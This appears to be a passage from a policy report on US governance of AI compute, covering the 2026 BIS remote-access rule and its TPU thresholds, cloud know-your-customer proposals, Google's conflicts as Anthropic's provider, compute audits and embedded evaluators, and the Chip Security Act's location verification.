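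The July version would also have barred states from imposing new duties of this kind on AI developers, and the summary named SB 53 and the RAISE Act as targets. On 19 November Trahan released a revised summary under which state laws more protective than the bill would remain in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

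The Trump administration has opposed state regulation without replacing it with federal reporting requirements. Executive Order 14365, of December 2025, created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, but an executive order cannot repeal them. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, asks developers to let the government examine advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the review as voluntary and notes that major developers could decline to take part.

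Neither Executive Order 14409 nor the FRONTIER Act, as summarized in July, revives the duty to report clusters. If the bill passed in that form, an outside verifier could examine the records behind a Gemini model, but Google still wouldn't have to tell the federal government how many TPUs it has in the United States or where they are.

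## The November 2026 US rule on remote access and Google's cloud customers

Since November 2026 the federal government has held Google responsible for some customers who rent TPUs abroad. Before then, the headquarters test meant that an exporter needed a license to ship a TPU rack to the Singapore office of a Shanghai company, but the same office could rent that rack over the internet without anyone applying for a license.

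### Why renting a chip was not an export

The gap came from BIS's reading of its rules. A cloud provider sends customers the results of calculations without moving the chips. In January 2009 BIS concluded in an advisory opinion that export controls don't apply to a company that supplies computing capacity this way. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

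As BIS tightened the rules on chip shipments after 2022, renting chips became more attractive. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes cloud access as an easier option for companies that can't buy the chips. Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting chips, supplies Chinese companies with computing power from data centers in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

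BIS has not said how much computing power Chinese companies rent. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that by the end of 2026 China could have remote access to the equivalent of about 1 million Nvidia H100s (range 680,000 to 1.46 million). It projects about 2.8 million for the end of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026).

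When an exporter did need a license, BIS could attach conditions about remote users. Under a policy published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January, applicants for certain licenses had to list remote users from China, Russia and six other places, and the company receiving the chips had to screen its customers. But Google needed no license to send TPUs to its own data center in Finland, so BIS could not attach such conditions to those shipments.

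### What section 744.24 requires

The new section 744.24 of the export regulations took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS made the license requirement for the chips depend on who will use them remotely, rather than declaring that renting is an export. A company needs a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced AI chips, or machines that contain them, if it has "knowledge" that they are going to a data center that will supply more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies from Country Group D:5 or Macau, as defined by the headquarters test. BIS decides applications case by case.

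The rule covers products by their export classification, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026) points out, and doesn't name any chipmaker. It therefore applies to TPUs as well as to Nvidia's chips.

Under the export regulations, a company has "knowledge" of something if it is aware of a high probability that it is true, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can infer this awareness from a deliberate failure to look. According to BIS's summary, the rule also requires data centers, chip exporters and foreign foundries to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the listed countries.

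A license can become necessary long after the chips arrive. Suppose Google installs a TPU cluster in Finland for Gemini and two years later rents 400 Ironwood chips in it to a Chinese company. The owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer must get a license because the chips' use has changed, even though they haven't moved. Morrison Foerster adds that this applies even if the company holding the chips had no part in the original export. Building a US chip into a foreign server doesn't avoid the rule either, because, unlike some export rules, it has no exemption for foreign products with a small share of US content.

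BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that an online shop uses to suggest products or a social network uses to choose posts. A cloud company that relies on this exemption needs to know what its customer is doing as well as who the customer is. The customer's activity may be hard to establish, because the bill would look the same if a customer rented 1,000 TPUs to rank videos and also used the chips to train a language model at night.

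Data centers that already supplied Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". These restrictions would apply to new chips, not those a data center already has. They would still be a serious threat to Google, which needs to keep shipping new TPUs to its data centers abroad. Companies can comment on the rule until 19 January, which leaves BIS about four weeks to change it before the February deadline.

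### How many TPUs reach the threshold

The threshold is a total for all the chips that a data center makes available to the companies in question. To find how many chips that is, divide it by the TPP of one chip. For Ironwood:

12,000,000 ÷ 36,912 ≈ 325

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| TPU v5p | 7,344 | 1,634 |
| Nvidia H100 | about 15,800 | about 760 |
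| Ironwood | 36,912 | 326 |
| TPU 8t | 55,400 to 110,700 | 109 to 217 |

The TPU 8t has a range because the bit length behind its stated speed is uncertain.

326 Ironwoods make up about 3.5 percent of a full pod of 9,216 chips. If Google rented an entire pod to a Chinese company, the rental would be about 28 times the threshold. But the threshold applies only to the computing power that goes to companies from the listed places, so a data center with 50,000 Ironwoods can rent 300 of them to Chinese customers without a license under this section.

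At 40 percent utilization with 8-bit numbers, 325 Ironwoods would need about 193 days to perform 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and more than five years to perform 10^26, the threshold in California and New York. A Chinese developer below the limit could therefore train useful models but could not train a frontier model in any reasonable time. The limit is also about 67 times lower than the one BIS proposed in 2024 for reporting clusters. The lower limit makes sense because BIS is worried about Chinese companies running advanced models as well as training them, and running one can take far fewer chips.

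If the Institute for Progress is right about the million H100s, Chinese companies have access to roughly 1,300 times the threshold. They could avoid the license requirement only by spreading their work over more than a thousand unconnected data centers, which would be impractical for training a large model.

The rule's threshold uses TPP, which measures how fast the chips can work but not how long the customer has them. Unless BIS allows some kind of averaging, a company that rents 2,000 Ironwoods for an hour exceeds the threshold, while one that rents 300 for a year does not, even though the second company gets over 1,300 times as much computing.

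### One company as exporter, owner and operator

For Nvidia's chips, the knowledge that triggers the license requirement is usually divided between companies. Nvidia or a server maker ships the machines, and a cloud company decides who may rent them, so the seller has to ask the cloud company about its customers. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, Nvidia started doing something like this shortly before the rule came out, by telling cloud providers that at least 51 percent of their revenue had to come from outside China.

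Nobody is in a position to set such a condition for the TPUs in Google's own data centers. Broadcom delivers many of them, but it is filling Google's orders. A seller of merchant chips might not know whom its buyer serves, but Google would find it very hard to claim the same, because it designs the TPU, arranges the shipment, owns the building and signs the contract with the cloud customer. If Google Cloud knows that a customer has a Chinese parent, BIS is unlikely to accept that the employees who shipped the racks did not know.

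The knowledge condition is stricter on paper for an integrated developer, but BIS depends on Google to apply it properly. BIS's summary mentions regular reports only on shipments to the five countries with the extra license requirement, not on cloud customers. The customer's records of what it rented are a useful check in other settings, but a Chinese company has little reason to show those records to BIS if it would lose access to the chips by doing so.

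The rule is clearer about Google's duty to investigate its customers' ownership than about what Google should do with some of the findings. The license requirement depends on where a customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, but the investigation must also cover indirect ownership and control. If a Chinese investment fund were the largest shareholder in a Singapore start-up, with 40 percent, Google would have to find that out, but the fund might not count as the start-up's parent. BIS's summary doesn't give a percentage at which a shareholder would become a parent.

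The rule also covers "direct or indirect access", so Google has to consider who might use the chips through its customers. An American company might rent 1,000 TPUs in Finland and let a Chinese laboratory use them. Google would need a license if it knew about this when it shipped the chips. If the American company made the arrangement later, BIS would probably have to work out whether Google or the American company had made the transfer.

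Selling TPUs puts Google in the same position as Nvidia. Before it ships TPU systems to an Oracle data center abroad, Google has to consider whom Oracle will serve. Oracle has to investigate the same customers once the systems are running, so both companies are responsible for getting the answer right. With Crux AI the second check may be weaker, because Google helped found the company. Even a TPU that Google uses only for its own research may need a license, because section 744.24, as BIS describes it, applies if the data center serves Chinese companies above the threshold. If Google ships research TPUs to Singapore or any of the other four countries with the extra license requirement, it avoids a license there only if the shipper files the required reports.

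### Whether Google's sites count as one

BIS adds together the capacity of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Google's network already does much of this, so Google can't stay below the threshold just by splitting a Chinese customer's chips among several countries. If Google rented a Chinese company 110 Ironwoods in each of Finland, Belgium and Singapore, the total would be 330, and Google would probably need a license.

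It is still uncertain how far the links extend. Almost every data center is connected in some way to every other, and a company can copy backups between two sites without being able to train a model across them. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to work out whether BIS might count the sites as one. It also suggests that they consider separating the computing power for Chinese customers from the rest, and recommends commenting to BIS on the aggregation rules.

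The uncertainty matters most to a company like Google. A local operator with three independent sites could presumably rent 300 Ironwoods at each site to Chinese companies, while Google, which has spent years joining its sites together, might be allowed 325 in total.

It is also unclear whether BIS adds together the computing power that different customers rent. Its explanation refers in one passage to computing power for "an entity" with a Chinese headquarters or parent, and in another to "companies". If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rented 40 Ironwoods, none would come close to the threshold alone, but together they would exceed it. A cautious provider would count all 400, which requires knowing who owns every small customer. Google can at least count them from one set of accounts.

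### Whether using Gemini counts as using the chips

Instead of renting TPUs, a Chinese-owned company could pay Google to use Gemini, which runs on them. The hardest question for Google is whether this counts as "indirect access" to computing power, because so much of its capacity goes to serving its own models.

BIS has long held that a company doesn't export software by letting foreigners use it on a US server, as long as they can't download it and don't receive any code, license key or controlled technology. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* says the new rule narrows the old position on remote access without entirely overturning it. An ordinary Gemini customer also has much less control than one who rents a cluster. The Gemini customer can't load its own program, train a new model from scratch or choose which chips process its requests.

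But BIS wants to restrict the computing power used for "training or running" advanced models, and Google is running one when it serves Gemini to a Chinese company. The rule also applies to computing power supplied "to or for" such a company. Some uses are closer to renting chips, such as paying Google to reserve capacity for a customer's own queries or to fine-tune a model on the customer's data. BIS will probably leave ordinary use alone, because otherwise it would be restricting chatbots in a rule about data centers, but a company with a large reserved capacity would be wise to ask BIS.

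Even if hosted models count, only heavy users would reach the threshold. A hypothetical model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs about 2 × 10^11 operations to produce one. 325 Ironwoods running at 10 percent of their peak speed could produce about 750,000 tokens per second with this model, or 65 billion a day.

BIS couldn't do this calculation for Gemini, because Google doesn't publish the model's parameter count or the utilization of its chips. A bill for 65 billion tokens could correspond to 100 Ironwoods or 1,000. If Google rented the TPUs to another developer, such as Anthropic, the number of chips would appear in the contract, but Google might know nothing about the people using the model.

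### Data centers inside the United States

BIS's summary of the rule refers to "overseas data centers", but a later passage says "data centers, wherever located". Even under the second wording, Google probably does not need a license to serve a Chinese company from Iowa, because the license requirement applies to an export, a reexport or a transfer within a foreign country, and a TPU that goes to Iowa and stays there involves none of these. It is less certain whether chips in Iowa count toward the total for a linked data center in Finland.

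If this reading is right, a Chinese company that loses access to TPUs in Singapore could try to rent some in the United States, even though the rule is meant to keep the computing power away from that company. American officials could at least demand the records there without asking a foreign government for help.

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS a firmer basis to handle such cases. Representative Michael Lawler introduced the bill in 2025, and the House passed it on 12 January 2026. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that the bill would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled items through the internet or cloud services. BIS could then require a license for the service itself, without having to identify a shipment or transfer. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the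 bill aims to extend export controls to some foreign access to computing power located in the United States.

By mid-November 2026 the bill had passed only the House. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* lists Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons as backers of the Senate version. The Senate has until early January, when the term ends, to pass the bill. The bill would authorize BIS to restrict remote access, but BIS would still have to write the rules, including any threshold.

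### Reactions from industry and governments

BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, which surprised some specialists. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations responded, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

Lawyers have been more concerned with what the rule implies about past projects. Morrison Foerster says BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data center projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. A company that relied on the 2009 opinion would object to any suggestion that it had broken the law. The firm also warns that some of the changes were unexpected and will have major effects on many industries.

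*New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, examines the consequences for industry and for competition with China. Cloud companies outside the United States had already begun to worry about losing business when Nvidia set its revenue condition. Udinmwen reported one reaction: "It will definitely hurt business." Demand for Google's TPUs exceeds supply, so Google has other uses for them if it turns Chinese customers away. But a small provider in Malaysia that built its data center for those customers may have nobody to replace them.

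Two of Singapore's ministries responded that they were consulting affected companies about the impact and that they "do not condone" companies using links to Singapore to get around other countries' laws, according to EconoTimes. Singapore has good reason to cooperate, because Commerce says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status in the export control system.

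That threat works only if the governments concerned can detect the evasion. Malaysia has already had to ask the US government which firms are importing Nvidia's chips, and would find it even harder to learn who is renting them from abroad.

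## Know-your-customer rules when the cloud provider competes with its customers

The November 2026 rule on remote access requires Google to investigate who owns the companies that rent its TPUs, but only for export licensing. Nearly three years earlier, the Commerce Department had proposed a broader know-your-customer (KYC) rule. KYC rules require a provider to establish who its customers are and sometimes what they do. They come from banking, where a bank seldom competes with the companies whose accounts it watches, but Google Cloud rents TPUs to laboratories whose models compete with Gemini.

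### The customer-identification rule of January 2024

The Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) covered American providers of "infrastructure as a service", meaning companies that rent out computing resources on which customers run software they choose. TPU rental fits that definition, but a subscription to Gemini probably doesn't.

Under the proposal, a provider would have had to collect every customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and internet addresses, and verify the identity of foreign customers. If the customer was a company, the provider would also have had to identify anyone who owned at least 25 percent of it or substantially controlled it. The provider would have had to keep the records for two years after the customer closed or last used the account. Foreign resellers of American cloud services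 would have had to make the same checks.

The rule would also have required providers to report, within 15 days, any transaction that could let a foreign customer train a large model with the potential to help in cyberattacks. Commerce left the technical threshold to a later notice. The report would have included the estimated number of operations, the planned start and end dates, the model of accelerator and the customer's measures for protecting the weights. It would also have listed any unauthorized access to the weights or source code in the previous four years.

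Commerce also considered providers that invest in their customers. In one of its examples, an American company buys a stake in a foreign developer and pays partly in credits for its own computing infrastructure. The company must report the transaction if it has reason to believe that the developer will use the credits to train a large model of this kind.

The comment period ended on 29 April 2024, and Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule. The training reports and reseller duties came from Executive Order 14110, which has since been revoked. The basic identity checks come from Executive Order 13984 of January 2021, so the revocation did not remove their legal basis.

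Even if Commerce had finished the rule, the government would have learned almost nothing from it about Anthropic, Google's largest known TPU customer. Anthropic is a Delaware corporation based in San Francisco, so Google would have recorded its contact details without having to verify them or report its training runs. The same is true of Thinking Machines Lab. Google would have had to report on a French laboratory that trained a large model in Iowa, but the duty would have been less direct if the laboratory had contracted with a foreign subsidiary of Google, because Commerce did not count such subsidiaries as American providers.

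The rule might also have covered Gemini, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and a British subsidiary is a foreign person under the rule. But the definition of infrastructure as a service refers to products "offered to a consumer", and Google could reasonably have argued that its own laboratory was not a consumer.

### Four jobs for a cloud provider

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) made a more ambitious proposal. Cloud companies would act as intermediaries between regulators and frontier developers, whether foreign or domestic, much as airlines check passengers and banks look for money laundering. Providers would be responsible for security, record keeping, verification and enforcement.

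Security means protecting the buildings, hardware and networks so that nobody can steal a customer's model. Heim and colleagues think current defenses are probably adequate against opportunistic attackers if the customer also takes care, but not against state-backed hackers. Google's rivalry with its customers matters least for security, because Google needs the same protection for Gemini.

Record keeping mostly means retaining the data the provider already collects for billing and maintenance. A regulator could then find out after an accident who had trained a model, or follow national trends in computing use from anonymized totals.

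The provider would verify who the customer is, what kind of work the chips are doing and how much compute the work takes. It can do much of this without reading the customer's code or data.

| Information | Does the provider normally have it? | What a regulator could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Chips rented and hours of use | Yes | The most compute the customer could have used |
| Power draw and traffic between machines | Yes | Which machines work together, and probably on what kind of task |
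| How busy the chips and their memory are | Sometimes | A closer estimate of the compute used |
| Code, training data and model design | No | What the customer is training, and on what |

If a laboratory rented 50,000 Ironwoods for 90 days, the chips could perform at most 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP at their 8-bit peak rate, about 18 times the threshold in California and New York. The cloud provider can calculate that maximum from the invoice alone, but the same invoice could cover one very large training run, a dozen smaller ones or a chatbot with millions of users.

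The provider can look for large training runs by monitoring how the machines behave. These runs keep thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular patterns of communication between them and little traffic to the internet. Researchers used data on more than 3,000 jobs from an MIT computing system to train programs that could tell ten model architectures apart with 95 percent accuracy. Heim and colleagues warn against expecting the same accuracy in a commercial data center. The researchers had run most of the jobs themselves, under more uniform conditions, and even a 5 percent error rate may be too high if each mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. A customer could also disguise a training run, though this would probably slow the run down.

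Customers can also stay below a reporting limit by dividing a training run between providers, as some criminals do with bank deposits. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers record both the rate at which a customer can compute and the total compute used, and share information with each other. Honest customers also use several providers. Anthropic, for example, trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, and calls Amazon its primary cloud provider and training partner. Google's records alone could therefore badly understate the compute behind a Claude model.

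Enforcing the rules means refusing or cutting off computing power to a customer that breaks them. Providers can already close an account, but they can't reliably block a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data.

### What Google supplies to Anthropic

In October 2025, Anthropic announced a plan worth tens of billions of dollars to use up to one million TPUs. It expected the plan to bring well over a gigawatt of capacity online in 2026 (*Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services*). On 6 April, Google Cloud (2026) announced several more gigawatts starting in 2027, partly through its own cloud services and partly as TPUs supplied through Broadcom. Tom's Hardware put the Broadcom part at 3.5 gigawatts and reported that the vast majority of the new infrastructure would be in the United States.

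*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) draws on the company's stock market filing to describe a hosting contract that Anthropic and Google signed in March 2026 and amended through October. Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033, an average of about $16.5 billion a year, and must pay the difference if it uses less. It also expects to buy $125 billion to $150 billion of additional TPU computing for 2028 to 2031, which is not in the filing's table of obligations. Reuters' *Anthropic commits to $200B Google cloud deal with chip capacity* (2026) had earlier reported $200 billion over five years, based on a single unnamed person. That figure doesn't necessarily conflict with the filing, which gives a minimum, but the filing is much better evidence.

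Google also invests in Anthropic, its customer. Parameter puts Alphabet's reported stake at about 14 percent and its investment pledges at up to $40 billion. Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. Google may also buy $10 billion of Class N shares at the offering price, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says Class N stock is held mainly by strategic business partners and has no vote except where the law requires one, so these shares would give Google little formal control.

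Outsiders can check little of this against Google's disclosures. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' 2026 securities filings and counted 18 business ties. Each side named the other in only four, and neither Google's shareholding nor its cloud contract was among them. Anthropic also blacked out the price per pod and the revenue targets. A regulator would have to demand the two companies' accounts to compare them.

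Broadcom also supplies Anthropic with TPUs but doesn't compete with it in building models, so it has less reason to misuse what it learns. But a company that leases out equipment may know only how many machines it delivered. Broadcom also isn't financially neutral, because according to Rijo, it has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in interest-bearing notes from Anthropic in place of rent for the chips.

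### What Google could learn about a rival

Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. These figures cover all of Anthropic's chips, so the split for TPUs alone may differ. Still, much of what Anthropic does on rented machines is probably the work a competitor would most like to know about.

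Google can see from billing records how many chips a customer has and when it adds more. If Google also collects data from the machines, it may be able to see when a large training run begins, stalls or finishes, and how efficiently the customer uses the hardware. When thousands of chips switch from training to serving, a new product may be close. None of this depends on a reporting rule. Google already needs the billing data to charge its customers, and its contracts and internal access controls limit what its employees may do with that data.

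The harm from a rule depends on what new information it gives the provider. The 2024 proposal would have added a lot, because the training report would have gone through the provider. If Congress required the same report from American laboratories, Anthropic would have to tell Google the expected size and dates of its next training run, and disclose any theft of its model weights in the past four years. Google could use the dates to time a Gemini release, or to charge a high price for extra capacity when Anthropic was in the middle of a run and couldn't easily leave.

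Google's own interests could also distort its reporting. It gains if it reports a rival on thin evidence, since an investigation could delay the rival's model by weeks, but it also gains if it overlooks a violation by a company it supplies and invests in. Heim and colleagues worry mainly about overlooked violations, writing that close partners have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" because both profit from rapid progress. That seems the more likely problem with Anthropic, given the size of Google's contract and stake. Google could easily be more tempted to report too readily when the customer is a smaller laboratory in which it owns no shares.

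Enforcement is the hardest job to give Google because it competes with some of its cloud customers. If it cut off a rival's access to TPUs on its own suspicion, outsiders could not easily tell whether this was a safety measure or sabotage. Heim and colleagues want formal rules on when a developer may use computing power at a given scale, and a process for appeals. A sensible further step would be to let a provider that also builds models suspend a laboratory's access only on a regulator's order, except in an emergency such as an ongoing cyberattack.

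### Keeping the reports away from the competitor

Google could assign the reports to compliance staff who have no part in developing Gemini or setting cloud prices. The 2024 proposal included a basic form of this safeguard, which would have required providers to limit access to the records to people with a need to know. The Commerce Department did not define that need, though a Gemini researcher seems unlikely to have one. Banks keep similar barriers between departments. These barriers cost little, but a customer would have trouble discovering that someone had breached one.

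Another safeguard is for Google to report less to the regulator, such as only that a customer had passed a compute threshold, or a quarterly total of chip-hours. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers might report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This protects customers well when the provider is neutral, but it would leave Google, a competitor and shareholder, to decide what looks suspicious.

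The most promising safeguard is for each company to report directly to the regulator. Anthropic would send its planned compute, dates and security incidents, while Google would send only the chip-hours it had billed. Google would learn nothing new about Anthropic. The regulator could also compare the two reports more reliably than under the 2024 design, because neither company could adjust its figures to match the other's. The regulator would have more work, since for Claude it would need to combine reports from at least Google and Amazon. Heim and colleagues also hope that chips will eventually let a customer prove facts about its work to a regulator without revealing the rest, but nobody had fully tested this in commercial use when they wrote.

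Competition law could address the conflict of interest itself. Heim and colleagues suggest limiting the partnerships that create the strongest incentives to collude, and note that platform owners in many industries face restrictions on what they may do on their own platforms. The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers in January 2024. The most drastic remedy would be to separate Google Cloud from Google DeepMind. Gemini would then have an outside provider with its own set of records, which would remove most of the problem, but the separation would be extraordinarily expensive for that benefit. Ordinary competition cases also take years, so they could punish misuse of a customer's data but would rarely stop it in time.

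### Who reports on Gemini?

When Google trains Gemini on its own TPUs, no outside provider can report on it. Under Heim and colleagues' proposal, a company in this position can't escape its duties by classifying the work as internal or failing to name itself as a customer. Google Cloud would have to keep the same records on Google DeepMind as on Anthropic. Those records would help when someone made an honest mistake, but Alphabet would still employ everyone who signed the reports. Heim and colleagues also recommend extra outside scrutiny of such companies, a whistleblower scheme and perhaps operating licenses that depend on compliance.

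Somebody would still have to look at the records, and there are several candidates.

| | Internal compliance unit | Outside auditor | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Google | Separate firm, probably paid by Google | Separate research organization |
| Main strength | Knows the systems and can act at once | Can compare purchases, inventory and logs | May hear of a model that nobody has reported |
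| Main weakness | Answers to Google's management | Visits periodically and may rely on records Google selects | Few people, with access that Google has agreed to |

An internal unit is the easiest to set up, and either of the others would need its help to find the right logs. It could also block any training run that lacks a compute estimate. But it would depend for its budget and access on Google's leadership, who might be the people trying to conceal a model.

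An auditor could test whether Google's figures add up:

chip-hours available = Google's training and research + Google's services + rentals + idle time and repairs

One million Ironwood chips provide 2.16 billion chip-hours over 90 days. Suppose Google attributes 900 million of those hours to cloud customers, 800 million to its services, 160 million to idle time and repairs, and 200 million to its own training and research. That leaves 100 million unaccounted for. At 40 percent utilization with 8-bit numbers, the missing hours would be enough for about 6.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so the gap would be a serious audit finding.

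The auditor could confirm the rentals with the customers, who have their own bills. Google's commercial business would make its private use easier to check, because an inflated rental figure would not match what Anthropic and the others had paid for. The method is weaker for smaller omissions. Under the same assumptions, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 15 million chip-hours, which is only 0.7 percent of the total, and a careless estimate of Google's idle time could be off by that much. The auditor would therefore also have to sample individual jobs and ask what they were for. No American law now requires such an audit, though the FRONTIER Act would.

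Embedded evaluators work inside a laboratory for an extended period. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to its own employees'. It compared these evaluators to the examiners that regulators station in banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's stock market filing to mean that Anthropic will keep this commitment on its own but wants wider measures to slow frontier development to apply to the whole industry.

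OpenAI followed in November with agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which it described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Both companies entered these arrangements voluntarily, so a government can't rely on them as it would on a legal right of inspection.

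It is unclear how far either arrangement extends to compute records. An evaluator with an employee's access may well see how many chips a particular project is using, but confirming a company's total requires purchase records and the logs of every cluster. An assessor at OpenAI would need a scope that included those records and logs. Six people would also struggle to audit a fleet of accelerators alongside their main work on models and safety. However, because they talk to the staff, they might hear about a model that isn't on any list, whereas an auditor can find 15 million missing chip-hours only by looking for them.

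Google does not appear to have announced any comparable arrangement. Its technical reports describe safety tests of Gemini by outside groups, but a tester who can only query a finished model can't tell how much compute Google used to train it, or whether the company has trained a larger one.

If Google did invite evaluators, they would need access to its scheduler, the software that assigns chips to jobs. The scheduler's records should include work on models that have no public name. Google would have to hide the details of its cloud customers' jobs but could show evaluators each customer's total use. METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. If it also worked at Google, and Google and Anthropic let it compare their records, it could check how many chip-hours Google had rented to Anthropic. Nobody can check this from the two companies' public filings.

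## The Chip Security Act and proving where a chip is

Export records show where a company sent a chip, but not where the chip is a year later. The Chip Security Act would require companies to keep checking that the advanced chips they have sent abroad are not in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Congressional leaders have agreed to add the act to the annual defense bill.

### From location tracking to a choice of methods

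Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the bill in May 2025. A version posted that August (US House of Representatives, 2025) would have required every advanced chip to have a mechanism "that permits location verification" before export. By the time the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted on the bill, on 26 March 2026, location verification was only one of several options.

The committee approved the bill 42 to 0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the bill had gained urgency a week earlier, when prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the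 bill would cost the government only $12 million through 2031.

On 28 June, Huizenga proposed adding a revised text of the Chip Security Act to the House defense bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the leaders needed, agreed on 3 December to include the Act. The negotiators had not released the final wording by the next day, so the details may differ from the June text.

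The deadlines have become much longer since the bill's introduction, as Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, complains.

| Step | May 2025 bill | June 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Security mechanisms for exported chips | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Duty to report possible diversion or tampering | Within 180 days | Optional part of a rule due within one year |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
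| Requirement to use the stronger mechanisms | Mandatory if Commerce finds them appropriate | Optional |

If the President signed the June text at the end of December 2026, the Commerce Department would have to send its recommendations to Congress by late July 2027 and propose a rule by late September. Exported chips would need a mechanism by the end of 2027, but Commerce might not require stronger ones until the end of 2030. These are the latest dates the text allows, and Rehman wants Commerce to move much faster.

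The weaker reporting duty may matter more than the delay. Under the committee's March text, Commerce had to require companies to report whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not gone to an embargoed country. If a chip stopped responding and the company couldn't fix the problem in a reasonable time, it would have had to tell BIS, even without evidence of smuggling. Under the June text, Commerce may impose this duty but doesn't have to. Without it, a company that lost contact with 500 chips could perhaps not report it until the next audit.

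### What counts as a chip security mechanism

The June text covers products in 3A090 and 4A090, the main export categories for AI chips, and in the related ".z" codes, if they are designed or marketed for data centers. A TPU qualifies even if Google never offers it to anyone, but ordinary central processors and network switches do not. Commerce would decide who must provide the mechanism, except that a foundry such as TSMC would have no duty to do so.

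Despite its name, a chip security mechanism need not be anything in the chip. The text lists four options:

- regular audits or inventories at the place where the chips are supposed to be
- regular statements by a US company, its subsidiary or another company Commerce considers reliable, confirming that it can account for all the chips
- location signals, in which the chip answers a trusted server over a network
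- any other method, or combination of methods, that Commerce finds can show with significant confidence that nobody has illegally diverted the chip.

Commerce would choose among these and could set different requirements for different regions and companies. A little-known reseller in Malaysia might have to accept location signals and audits while Google only had to send in statements.

Rehman objects that the audits are only "periodic". An operator that knows when inspectors are coming can move equipment before they arrive, which is why nuclear inspectors also make visits at random or at very short notice. Moving TPU racks in and out of a building would take a lot of work, but a company with several sites might manage it with enough warning. Commerce could provide for surprise visits in its rule, since nothing in the Act's text prevents them.

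### Locating a chip by the delay of a signal

To locate a chip by signal, a server sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back, and the server checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took. Because the number is random, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond. It has to travel to the chip and back, so the server can calculate the farthest the chip could be:

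maximum distance = round-trip time in milliseconds × 200 km ÷ 2

A reply within one millisecond places the chip within about 100 km of the server. The chip is usually much closer than that, because cables rarely run in a straight line, and routers and the signing itself add time. These delays can only make a chip look farther away than it is. A chip could be beyond the 100 km limit mainly if it is connected by radio or some new kinds of fiber, which carry signals at close to 300 km per millisecond. If the operator might be using one of these, the safe limit for a one-millisecond reply is 150 km.

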